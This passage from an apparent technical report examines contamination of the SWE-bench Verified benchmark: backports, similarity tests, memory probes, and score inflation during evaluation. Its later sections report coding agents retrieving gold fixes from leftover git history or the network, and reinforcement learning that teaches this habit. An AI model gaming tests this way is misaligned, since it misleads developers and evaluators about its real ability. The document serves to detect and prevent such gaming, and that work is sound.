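| Form | How it arises | What usually changes | What usually stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backport | Maintainers apply a fix to an older release branch, usually with Git's cherry-pick command | Commit hash, base commit | Repository, ticket number, added lines |
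| Resubmitted pull request | Someone takes over an abandoned pull request or opens a new one | Pull request number, author, hashes | Ticket number, most of the patch |
| Fork | Someone copies the repository and applies the fix there | Owner, pull request number | File paths, added lines |
| Vendored copy | A project keeps a library's source code inside its own repository | Repository, file path, import statements | Most of the file |
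| Installed package | The training environment contains a released version of the library | Repository, start of the file path | Whole files |

The last two are often copies of finished code, with no separate change to find. But updating a vendored library does produce a change. When pip's maintainers move to a new version of Requests, the pull request can include several Requests fixes mixed with unrelated edits. Containment would be high for any gold patch among those fixes, but Jaccard similarity could be very low.

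The easiest way to start checking installed packages is by version number. `git tag --contains <hash>` lists the tagged releases that include the fix with that commit hash. The auditor can compare these with the library versions installed in each training environment. The list omits maintenance releases that received the fix as a backport, because the backport has its own hash.

### Tracing a Django backport

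The instance django__django-11964 shows how a backport escapes most identifier checks. It concerns `TextChoices` and `IntegerChoices`, two classes for listing the permitted values of a database field. Chen, Lin and colleagues explain that converting one of these choices to text didn't give the expected value, and that the fix was to define a `__str__` method that returns it.

Both classes were new in Django 3.0, which was close to release and already had its own branch, so the maintainers needed the fix on both that branch and the main development branch. SWE-bench has the main-branch version, and Django 3.0 includes the backport.

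By convention, the message of a Django backport begins with the name of the release branch, here `[3.0.x]`. It then repeats the original message with its ticket number, and ends by giving the hash of the original commit. Suppose that a task pool built from individual commits, in the style of R2E-Gym, included this backport:

| Check | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw instance ID | Miss | The pool's ID contains a commit hash, not a pull request number |
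| Common key | No key | Maintainers usually push backports without a pull request |
| Base commit | Miss | The backport's parent commit is on the release branch |
| Fix commit | Miss | Cherry-picking creates a new hash |
| Original hash or ticket number in the commit message | Match | Only works if the pool keeps the message |
| Repository name | Match | Requires mapping `django` to `django/django` |
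| Issue text | Probably a miss | A language model wrote a new description |
| 13-grams created by the fix | Match | The added lines are the same |

The text search works well here because the fix includes a two-line explanatory comment. The added lines have 30 tokens when split at punctuation, so they contain 18 full 13-grams that would still match if the surrounding code were different. The nine-token guard in django__django-11451 is too short to contain a 13-gram, so the search could miss a backport to a branch where the rest of the function was different.

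Git has a tool for exactly this situation. The command `git patch-id` calculates a hash from the content of a change, ignoring line numbers and whitespace:

```bash
git show "$commit" | git patch-id --stable
```

A clean cherry-pick normally has the same patch ID as the original, however short the fix. The auditor can calculate the IDs for all 500 merged fixes and compare them with those of every training commit. The ID depends on file paths and the unchanged lines around the edit, so it won't match a vendored copy or an adapted backport. It also depends on the tests and release notes in the same commit, which maintainers often adjust when backporting. Restricting the diff to the files in the gold patch avoids that problem.

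Excluding the repository would have removed this backport too. A text search is needed for a copy of the same method in another project, because none of the identifiers in the table would match it.

### Clean-PR's test for similar training data

After removing benchmark repositories and applying their file and text filters, Zhu and colleagues used an embedding model to look for near-duplicates by meaning. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This can in principle find a fix that someone has reworded or rewritten.

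They joined the issue description to the patch for each training sample, and the problem statement to the gold patch for each Verified instance. They then embedded all 500 instances and about 390,000 Python samples with BGE-Code-v1 and scored each instance by its similarity to the closest training sample. They reasoned that if leaked examples had raised the resolved rate, the model trained on these samples should do better on instances with high scores.

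They divided the instances into five equal groups:

| Similarity to closest training sample | Instances | Resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.76 to 0.94 | 100 | 25.0% |
| 0.72 to 0.76 | 100 | 33.0% |
| 0.67 to 0.72 | 100 | 34.0% |
| 0.61 to 0.67 | 100 | 30.0% |
| 0.35 to 0.61 | 100 | 31.0% |

The model did worst on the instances most similar to its training data. The correlation between similarity and success was slightly negative (r = −0.061) and not statistically significant (p = 0.184). Zhu and colleagues also read the ten most similar pairs and found common programming idioms and library patterns, but no leaked tasks. They conclude that generalization explains the model's gains better than contamination does.

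The results make a broad effect unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.15 to 0.03, so any tendency to do better on more similar instances is likely to be very weak.

These results are much less informative about a small number of leaks. With 100 instances per group and a resolved rate near 30%, each rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The difference between the most and least similar groups is −6 points, with a 95% interval from about −18 to +6. If the training data contained the fixes for five instances in the most similar group, and the model resolved all five as a result, the group's rate would rise by three or four points, which is less than one standard error.

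Difficulty could also hide an effect. The most similar instances might be harder than average for reasons unrelated to training, and leakage could then have raised their resolved rate from, say, 20% to 25%. Comparing each group's result with that of a model that never saw the pull requests would check for this. Zhu and colleagues have such a model, which received only the later fine-tuning and resolved 17.6% of Verified. If leakage caused the improvement from 17.6% to 30.6%, the improvement should be largest in the most similar group. Zhu and colleagues could calculate each group's improvement from evaluations they have already run.

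The full training set covers 12 languages, so testing only Python left out about four fifths of the pull requests. This omission has a limited effect because those pull requests can't include a Python fix, except as a snippet in a description or comment. Zhu and colleagues had already discarded any pull request containing file types outside a fixed list for its language, and only Python's list includes Python files.

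Two other omissions in the embedding test are more important. The test covers the edits in each training sample but not the source files as they were before the change, which average 1,078 lines of code per sample, compared with 59 for the edits. If a fork or a vendored copy already contained a benchmark fix, the fix would be in those source files, and the test would miss it. File hashes would catch only exact copies. The test also leaves out the fine-tuning examples.

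A similarity of 0.94 is also hard to interpret for this embedding model. An auditor repeating the test could embed known near-duplicates, such as 50 Django backports with newly written issue texts, and measure their similarity to the original instances. If nearly all of them scored above 0.95, the absence of such scores in the real data would be good evidence that it contains no similar copies. If many scored around 0.8, the auditor would need to read far more than ten pairs.

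## What the base model and the teacher model may already have seen

The searches described so far cover only the agent training data. Even if a developer removes every Verified task from that data, the resulting model may still have memorized some of the fixes. The base model had already been trained on far more text, and a teacher model that generated the trajectories had its own large training corpus.

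### Benchmark code in pretraining data

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from web pages, books and code. The overlap with SWE-bench is easiest to see in The Stack, a public collection of GitHub code that several open models trained on. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found all 12 of Verified's repositories and 78.9% of its gold patches in the second version of The Stack, as reported in *BenchChecker*. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) found 10 or 11 of the 12 repositories behind SWE-bench Lite, depending on the version of The Stack.

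These datasets contain so many fixes because they usually include a recent copy of each repository, which has any earlier fix that nobody has since rewritten.

A separate study, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025), found that only 10.6% of Verified overlapped with the pretraining data of StarCoder, an open code model. That figure comes from a search for duplicates of the benchmark data, which experts then checked. This is probably a stricter test than looking for surviving lines of a patch.

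Developers of closed models don't publish their pretraining data, so we can only infer that a particular project was in it. That inference is fairly safe for projects as popular as Django and Requests.

Seeing code in training doesn't prove that a model memorized it, as Ramos and colleagues point out. They measured how well several open base models predicted the fixed files, using code from new repositories for comparison. SWE-bench Lite's files were unusually predictable for CodeGen, a 2022 model. Llama 3.1, which trained on about 30 times as many tokens by the paper's count, showed little difference between benchmarks.

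Some recent base models have memorized whole test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which four public base models answer a benchmark question and then keep writing. A benchmark item counts as leaked only if the model writes out its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval exercises this way, sometimes in their original order and with a typo intact. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. SWE-bench Verified wasn't among the 20 benchmarks tested, but the result shows that a developer can't assume a public base model is free of benchmark data.

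### What a teacher can pass on

The simplest way for a teacher model to pass on a memorized fix is to write it into a trajectory. Suppose the teacher is working on a login bug in another web project and reproduces the two-line guard that Django uses for a missing username. The trajectory now contains the gold patch of django__django-11451, although the task has nothing to do with Django. A search for the added lines could find it, but a check of IDs or repositories would not. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) makes the general point that a teacher able to reproduce its training data exposes any student trained on its outputs to that data.

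A teacher may also pass on knowledge that no text search could find. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained small teacher models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, including the questions they later used for testing. They then trained student models on data the teachers had produced that was unrelated to the benchmark, either answers to general instructions or sequences of numbers.

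A student model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 31.3% after training on the general answers. It scored 26.3% after training on similar answers from a teacher that had never seen GPQA. When the training data was number sequences, the scores were 29.8% and 28.3%. The test has 198 questions, so the first gap is ten questions and the second is three.

The gaps were larger on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, at about eight points with the general answers and nine with the number sequences. But the teacher had seen only the training questions for this test, so the student could have gained skill at the task, not the test answers. Mansurov and colleagues also distinguish between the two.

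It's unclear how far these results apply to coding agents. The models were small, the tests were multiple choice, and each teacher came from the same model family as its students. Training a Qwen model on Claude's trajectories mixes families, and Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden traits passed through number sequences only if teacher and student shared a base model. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also provides some evidence in the other direction. Students that learned to match a teacher's predictions memorized less of their training text than a model trained in the ordinary way.

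| Route | Where there is direct evidence | What remains an inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes in pretraining data | Public code datasets | Closed models' data |
| Base model remembers a fix | Individual instances, through prompting | How many of the 500 it remembers |
| Teacher writes a remembered fix into a trajectory | Only if someone searches the trajectories and finds it | How often it happens |
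| Teacher passes on knowledge through unrelated text | Small models on multiple-choice tests | Coding agents |

### OpenAI's memory probes

In the memory tests that led OpenAI to stop reporting Verified scores, GPT-5 questioned other models. For each of the 500 instances, it received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, then had 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change its prompts from turn to turn and write the first words of the other model's answer.

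After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. GPT-5 could easily have given the answer away, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. OpenAI doesn't say how many instances each model recalled.

The three published examples vary in strength:

- **GPT-5.2 on django__django-11451.** GPT-5.2 recalled the two added lines but put them at the top of the function. The gold patch puts them after the code that looks for the username under another field name. GPT-5.2's version would therefore reject a login that supplies an email address in its own field. The guard is also in current Django code, so the model could have learned it without ever seeing the issue.
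- **Claude Opus 4.5 on astropy__astropy-13236.** Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But these are lines that the pull request deleted, so they were in Astropy before the fix, and any agent that opened the file would see them. The prompt had already described the behavior that the pull request removed.
- **Gemini 3 Flash on django__django-11099.** From the ID alone, Gemini produced the subject of the issue, the new regular expression and the correct line numbers. This is much better evidence that it remembered the instance. It could have learned this from the pull request on GitHub instead of the benchmark, since the ID contains the pull request's number.

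OpenAI concludes only that every model had seen some of the problems and solutions, and doesn't try to separate memory of an instance from knowledge of its repository. It also ran the probes on SWE-bench Pro, where recall was much rarer and no model produced a complete gold patch. This suggests that GPT-5 wasn't simply leaking the answers. But Pro also uses different repositories, so the comparison can't show whether the models remembered specific instances or knew the repositories.

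OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In django__django-14725, for instance, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning correctly mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, which describe a later version of the repository and happen to reveal the parameter that the tests require.

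These tasks are unusual because they offer evidence that memory affects the score. If memory explained all 31 successes, it would account for 6.2 percentage points of GPT-5.2's resolved rate. However, OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one of the 31, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement.

### Finding the file from the issue alone

A file-path test asks a model which file contains a bug without letting it see the code. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the repository's name and the issue text. An answer was correct if it exactly matched one of the files that the real fix edited. They repeated the test on several other sets of tasks, three of which are useful to compare with Verified:

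| Tasks | Number | OpenAI o3 | Average of ten models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench instances | 200 | 69% | 64% |
| Newer issues from SWE-bench repositories | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 55% | 50% |

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam conclude that two kinds of memory explain the scores: memory of specific instances, which makes scores higher on Verified than on the newer issues, and a bias towards the 12 SWE-bench repositories, which makes scores low on outside repositories such as NumPy and pandas.

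The second conclusion depends on which of the paper's figures are right. The text gives 50–68% for the newer issues from SWE-bench repositories and less than 53% for outside repositories, which would suggest that the models do better on SWE-bench repositories. The bar chart, which the table above follows, gives 43–59% and 46–56%. On those figures, the models did no better on newer issues from SWE-bench repositories than on issues from other popular projects, so their advantage was limited to older issues.

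The obvious explanation is that the models memorized the old issues and their fixes, although the newer issues may also be harder to locate. There is little sign that the models were trained on the Verified list in particular. They scored only three or four points lower on average on other SWE-bench instances, and Verified leaves out the vaguest issues, which could easily explain the difference.

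On issues that mention no path, o3 still scored higher for Verified (70%) than for the newer issues (50%) or outside repositories (47%), so file names in the issue text don't explain the pattern.

In a second test, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam deleted the functions that each gold patch edits and asked eight of the models to write them again. On Verified, 34.9% of the 5-grams in Claude 4 Opus's answers matched the fixed functions, compared with 18.2% for the newer issues. Much of a fixed function is usually old code, so they also checked whether the answers were closer to the fixed version or the buggy one. Claude models' answers were slightly closer to the fixed version on Verified, while most models' answers were closer to the buggy version on newer issues. This comparison is a better test of whether models remember the fix itself, but the differences were only a few percentage points.

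A third test gave models the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified instances. The test had no comparison set, and a one-line change can be easy to guess from the code above it.

Prathifkumar and colleagues compared Verified with two other benchmarks. They took 500 issues from BeetleBox, 100 from each of five projects such as Ansible and LangChain, and 159 recent issues from SWE-rebench. They tested two Claude models with the issue alone and again with a list of the repository's files. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

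| Tasks | All files correct, issue only | At least one correct, issue only | At least one correct, with file list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |

The benchmarks aren't equally hard, which may explain part of the fivefold gap in the first column. Finding all the files is much easier if a fix edits only one. The first two columns are close for Verified and far apart for BeetleBox, as you'd expect if BeetleBox fixes usually edit more files. The gap between the benchmarks shrinks to a factor of 1.7 when finding one correct file is enough.

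The last column suggests that Claude's advantage came largely from knowing the file names, which is knowledge of the repository, such as how Django is laid out. Once it had a list of files, Claude did slightly better on the January issues than on Verified.

Prathifkumar and colleagues disagree. They argue that Claude must have seen the benchmark tasks, because if it had simply learned the layout of popular projects, it should also have done well on BeetleBox. But a model might know Django's layout far better than LangChain's, since Django is much older and its files have had years to appear in tutorials and error messages. Settling the question would have required new issues from the same 12 repositories. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam included such issues, so their design better separates memory of the benchmark tasks from memory of a project's layout.

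### Revealing the issue piece by piece, then disguising the repository

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried two approaches. In the first, experts broke each Verified issue into pieces, from broad to specific. The model received the ID and a few pieces, then more in each round, but never any code. The experts looked in its output for correct details that hadn't yet appeared in the prompt. They graded the best recall for each instance as none, a file or function name, the logic of the fix, or actual content from the patch or tests.

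Each model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the instances, and recalled patch or test content on more than 18%. Without a comparison on issues the models couldn't have seen, it's hard to know how much of this was guessing. A programmer who knows Django well could often name the right file after reading half an issue. Short fixes can sometimes be guessed too, but the 18% is better evidence of memorization than the 65%.

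For the second approach, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the repositories without changing their behavior. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered functions, and rewrote code near the bug. For example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. The software changed the names in the agent's commands back to the originals before running them.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
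| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | 42.3% |

Three of the four models lost 6 to 11 points. Gemini lost 14.4 points, but its test covered only the 300 instances with the strongest signs of recall, so its drop isn't comparable with the others.

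Renaming had the largest effect by far. The agents spent over 80% of their extra steps exploring the repository. On django__django-11999, one agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch. This looks mostly like lost familiarity with the repository, which is how Chen, Yang and colleagues interpret it. But new names also make a memorized patch harder to apply, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from lost familiarity.

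Disguising a repository could also make a task harder for any model, because good names make code easier to understand. To check this, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench issues from after its release. It resolved 17.3% both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since 17.3% is only 19 issues. A drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been four or five issues, which chance could hide. The issues also weren't specifically from Verified's repositories. Testing new Django issues with and without the disguise would show how much of the loss comes from familiarity with Django alone.

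### BenchChecker's two stages

BenchChecker estimates which fixes a model has seen, even if its developer discloses nothing about the training data. Wu and colleagues argue that comparing a model's patch with the gold patch is unreliable, because a model can work out the same fix independently or write a memorized fix differently. They look for two other kinds of evidence.

The first stage tests whether the model has seen the repository. The program finds snippets that recur within the repository and contain a word that is rare in other projects and hard to guess from the context. It gives the model the text before that word and counts how often the model supplies it. In its simplest form, the test asks how likely it is to get at least k correct answers out of n by chance, if each has probability P₀:

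p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

At a chance rate of 8%, which worked well for Python, guessing should produce about four correct answers in 50 queries. The probability of guessing ten or more correctly is about 0.006, so a model that gets that many right has probably seen the repository.

The second stage looks for the gold patch in a copy of the repository from the model's training cutoff, without querying the model. If the copy still contains the added code or something very similar, the instance counts as contaminated. In unclear cases, the program puts the later version of the code into the buggy repository and runs the benchmark's tests.

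Wu and colleagues tested the method on three open models, using The Stack v2 as the record of the models' training data. For StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, the method found about 98% of the contaminated instances and wrongly flagged 9% of the uncontaminated ones.

They then applied it to 159 leaderboard submissions, 123 for Verified and 36 for the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. The first stage flagged every repository for every closed model, so all the differences between instances came from the second stage. Two closed models with the same cutoff would therefore have the same instances flagged, regardless of what each had memorized.

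Removing the flagged instances lowered the resolved rates of the ten best Verified submissions by 5% to 12% in relative terms. The best submission fell from 78.8% of all 500 instances to 74.7% of the 174 that remained. But 14% of the remaining tasks should take one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. If the best submission had kept its original success rate at each difficulty level, it would have resolved 76.3% of the remaining tasks, so the harder mix of tasks explains about 2.5 points of the 4.1-point drop.

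The relative drop was over 20% for tasks that take one to four hours, and Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory when bugs are harder. But only 25 such tasks remained. The best submission resolved 9 of them, and 10 of the 17 it had supposedly seen. The other submissions were tested on much the same tasks, so their similar results add little evidence.

Older models showed larger drops, ranging from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for the best model of 2025. For GPT-4, the mix of difficulties explains only about a quarter of the drop. Wu and colleagues take the trend as a sign that newer models generalize better. That may be true, but a model that had also memorized the supposedly clean instances would show a small drop too. Those fixes were once public, and the second stage misses any that someone later removed or heavily rewrote. Code that needed rewriting may also have been harder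 to fix.

The method distinguishes exposure to a repository from exposure to a particular fix, but it doesn't measure memory of either. All ten leading submissions failed on 30 instances whose fixes the models had supposedly seen and solved 61 whose fixes they supposedly hadn't.

### Solving the same task several times

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tests for memorization by giving a model the same task in separate sessions. Song reasoned that a memorized patch should come out the same each time, while real problem-solving should produce some variety. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine Verified issues, five times each, without the repository. In separate runs with the repository, he removed the later Git history so the model couldn't look up the fix.

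For two of the three issues under suspicion, django__django-11451 and django__django-11099, Claude wrote the same patch all five times, within about six seconds and with no visible reasoning. For the third, astropy__astropy-13236, it wrote five different patches, and Song concluded that this version of Claude didn't remember the fix.

The two Django issues are poor test cases because their fixes are short. The first issue also explicitly suggests the guard, and the text that Gemini recited for the second includes the new regular expression. A model with no memory of either fix might write the same patch five times. Song doesn't separate memory of the instance from knowledge of Django. Nine issues are also too few to support a general threshold.

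Low similarity to the gold patch isn't conclusive either. *SWE Atlas* (2026) finds little resemblance between successful patches and the originals on two other types of coding task, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. It also reports that Anthropic screened Verified for signs of memorization before publishing scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Comparing a model before and after training

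Many papers on agent training report the same base model's score before and after training. The improvement that Pan and colleagues reported, for example, can't be due simply to their Qwen model having seen Django during pretraining, because any such exposure preceded both scores. If the agent software and the instances stay the same, the comparison also controls for the difficulty of the instances, but it doesn't control for benchmark knowledge that a teacher model adds during training.

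It also assumes that training helps equally on remembered and unfamiliar tasks. Let m be the share of instances that the base model remembers, and let Δₘ and Δᵤ be the gains on remembered and unfamiliar instances. Then:

total gain = m · Δₘ + (1 − m) · Δᵤ

If the gains on remembered and unfamiliar tasks are both 10 points, memory has no effect on the total. But if the model remembers 10% of the instances and gains 30 points on those, the total gain is 12 points, although the gain on unfamiliar tasks is still 10.

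This could easily happen with agents. Before agent training, a model may have memorized which Django file to change but still fail because it can't write a valid edit command or gets stuck in a loop. Training fixes these problems, so the model can use what it memorized. It has learned a real skill, but its score rises more than it would on new tasks.

Experiments outside agent training support this. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares models that saw benchmark items during pretraining with models that did not. The difference in their scores nearly vanished after more pretraining on clean data, but it returned by up to 4 points in later training, both with imitation of examples and with reinforcement learning. With imitation, the advantage was almost entirely on the benchmarks the contaminated models had seen.

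To test for this in an agent, the developer can run both versions of the model on Verified and on issues created after the base model's cutoff. If the gain is much larger on Verified, material the base model had already memorized may be contributing. The newer issues should come from the same repositories and be about as difficult. Otherwise, the comparison has the same weakness as BeetleBox.

Another option is to train the base model on two datasets of equal size, as Liu and colleagues did with their main and control sets. Both versions then learn to use the tools, so much of the effect of that learning on what the base model had already memorized should cancel out when the two are compared. The remaining difference is stronger evidence about the data, though weaker evidence about how well either model would do on new issues.

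Memory probes should also cover both versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, where Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden test requirements on 9 of 63 tasks and its predecessor on only one. A probe of the newer model alone wouldn't have shown the increase.

Probing only the finished model can also miss memorization that was detectable earlier in training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), detectors could often recognize contamination right after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning they performed close to random guessing, even though the models still retained what they had memorized of the benchmark. A developer should therefore save the base model and any intermediate versions, and probe those too.

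## Score inflation that arises during evaluation

The reported resolved rate could be too high even if neither the training data nor the model's weights contained any Verified fixes. The agent may look up the fix while working on the issue, or the developer may evaluate many versions of the agent and report the best score, and searching the training data cannot detect either problem.

### Fixes the agent can look up

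Agents work in a container, an isolated environment built from an image that packages the repository with the software it needs. The agent should see the project as it stood at the base commit. But Git stores a project's whole history, so the image may contain later commits, including the fix. An agent with network access can also find the fix online, because the merged pull request is public.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 60 attempts in each setting. The model resolved 30 (50.0%) in a sealed environment, which had no later history or network access, and 39 (65.0%) in an unsealed one. It had retrieved the fix in 19 of those 39 successes, using the history in 17 and the network in 7 (some used both).

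With so few attempts, the 95% margin on the 15-point gap is about 17 points either way if the attempts are independent. The trajectories are better evidence than the gap because they show the agent retrieving the fix. However, the unsealed environment produced only nine more successes than the sealed one, so the agent could probably have resolved about half of the 19 without help. Discounting all 19 would give a resolved rate of 33%, well below the 50% it achieved in the sealed environment. Rerunning the evaluation is therefore better than subtracting the retrieved fixes.

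Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, tested the history alone. They compared the original Pro images with copies from which they had removed all later commits, and kept internet access off in both cases. These are some of the 17 models they tested:

| Model | Original images | Later history removed | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
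| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.47% | 55.90% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

The other 11 models changed by less than two points. The paper's introduction gives the inflation as up to 6.9%, which leaves out the paper's result for Qwen3-Coder Next. Gupta and colleagues also list that model among those that scored higher with their agent software than in the developer's published results. The developer's score for Qwen3-Coder Next was 44.3%, and the advantage over it disappears when the later history is removed.

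Programmers routinely inspect a project's history, so an agent can find the fix without intending to cheat. When Gupta and colleagues instructed another model, Qwen3.6 27B, to consult the history before editing, it resolved 66.81% of tasks on images with later commits. Without the instruction, it resolved 51.40% on the same images and 49.68% on the cleaned ones.

The AI coding company Cursor closed both routes. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 then fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on Pro at its maximum effort setting, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the loss could have come from something other than blocked access to fixes, since an agent without network access can't read documentation online either. But a second model, which reviewed the trajectories without seeing which had passed, found that Opus 4.8 had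 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes.

Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point in Cursor's test and by 6.87 points in Gupta and colleagues' test, even though Cursor also restricted network access. The two groups used different agent software, and Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompts. A developer therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a gap that someone else measured.

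### Sealing the environment

Liu and colleagues found later history in Pro's current images but not in Verified's. SWE-bench's maintainers removed that history from Verified after researchers reported the problem in 2025, and Jain mentions further cleanup in early 2026. Anyone who downloaded the images earlier may still have the old ones, as Cursor did. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models retrieved existing fixes during early evaluations on Verified, and describes a case involving a Django task. It doesn't give the image version, but an outdated copy would explain the result.

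A benchmark's name doesn't identify the environment a developer used. Harbor's *cais/swebenchpro*, for example, has the same tasks as the original SWE-bench Pro but isolates the history and blocks GitHub. Blocking only GitHub leaves other sites accessible, and one agent in Cursor's tests found an online copy of SWE-bench that included the hidden tests and the gold patch.

There are two common ways to seal the history. Liu and colleagues delete all branches, tags and links to remote repositories, then purge the unreachable commits. Cursor replaces the repository with a new single-commit one and restores the original history for scoring. Either way, the developer should check the result inside the container. Liu and colleagues once trained for 240 steps before noticing that the cleanup hadn't run, and now check that no branches, tags or remote links remain.

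The network block has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent can change proxy settings inside its own container. Many setups still allow access to package registries so that the agent can install dependencies. The registries also contain later releases of the benchmark projects, so the developer should block them.

The image can also contain other copies of the code. *Maco-RL* removed installed copies of the target projects and leftover build files as well as the history. Even a newer version of a compiled program can reveal that a fix exists. In one of Cursor's examples, the agent couldn't reproduce a bug in the command-line tool jq because the installed version already had the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the issue and searched for the solution.

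Sealing makes some instances impossible to grade. Liu and colleagues excluded 17 of the 500 Verified instances, nine because their tests need the network and eight because of unrelated defects.

### The same fault in training environments

Leaving later commits accessible during training can do more lasting damage than leaving them accessible during evaluation, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever makes the tests pass. Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with later commits accessible. The share of attempts in which the agent ran a command that reached them rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Such attempts earned 0.30 more reward on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

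A developer can correct an inflated evaluation by sealing the environment so that the model can't retrieve answers, then running it again, but a model that has learned to retrieve answers in training needs retraining. Retrieval would inflate its score in an open evaluation, and in a sealed one it might do worse than a model trained for the same time to fix bugs.

This fault is common in public task pools. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which reviews the environments its developers used for reinforcement learning, found complete histories in SWE-Gym and in another pool, OpenSWE. After the developers removed the history, the agent still fetched the repository or the pull request's changes from GitHub in 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 attempts that earned full reward did so through network fetches. The developers couldn't always turn off the network because setup needs it to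 download code and dependencies, but they could cut the connection after setup where setup finishes before the agent starts.

None of this requires overlap with Verified. An agent can learn the habit on repositories that share nothing with the benchmark, so ID and text searches of the training set may not reveal the problem. Supervised fine-tuning carries the same risk, since a filter that keeps a teacher's successful attempts will also keep those in which the teacher looked up the fix. If the developer saved the trajectories, the auditor can search them for commands that read later history or contact a code-hosting site.

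### Choosing the best score

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and evaluate more than one. They may also try different sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. If they report the highest score, it will tend to be too high even if all the checkpoints and settings are equally good.

Suppose every candidate has a true resolved rate of 60%. A single run on Verified will score somewhat above or below that, because the agent solves some tasks only part of the time. If p is the chance of solving a given task, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p). Averaged over all tasks, this variance equals the share of tasks solved at least once in two attempts minus the share solved in one.

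Gupta and colleagues report both figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on Verified, 68.54% and 59.84%, a difference of 0.087. The standard deviation of a 500-task run is therefore √(0.087/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. With that much noise, the highest score would on average be:

| Candidates, all with a true rate of 60% | Best score, one run each | Best score, average of four runs each |
| --- | --- | --- |
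| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| 10 | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 | 62.7% | 61.3% |

Ten checkpoints with three settings each make 30 candidates, so a developer could gain 2.7 points without improving the model. Averaging four runs halves the effect. But more runs can't remove a second source of error, which is that one candidate may happen to suit these 500 tasks better than it would suit new ones.

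Liu and colleagues openly used Verified this way and call it their validation set, meaning the data for choosing between versions. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, considered three combinations of sampling settings, and reported each of their own checkpoints under the combination that scored highest on Verified. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% under its chosen settings, while its best checkpoint under fixed settings scored 64.2%. The table gives an expected gain of 0.6 points from picking the best of three equally good combinations with four runs each, so chance alone could explain the 0.8-point difference.

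Choosing a checkpoint is still sensible, since real checkpoints are not equally good. This model lost 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its peak. Selection also can't explain most of its improvement from 47.4% to 65.0%. The inflation from selection matters more when the claimed lead over another model is only a point or two.

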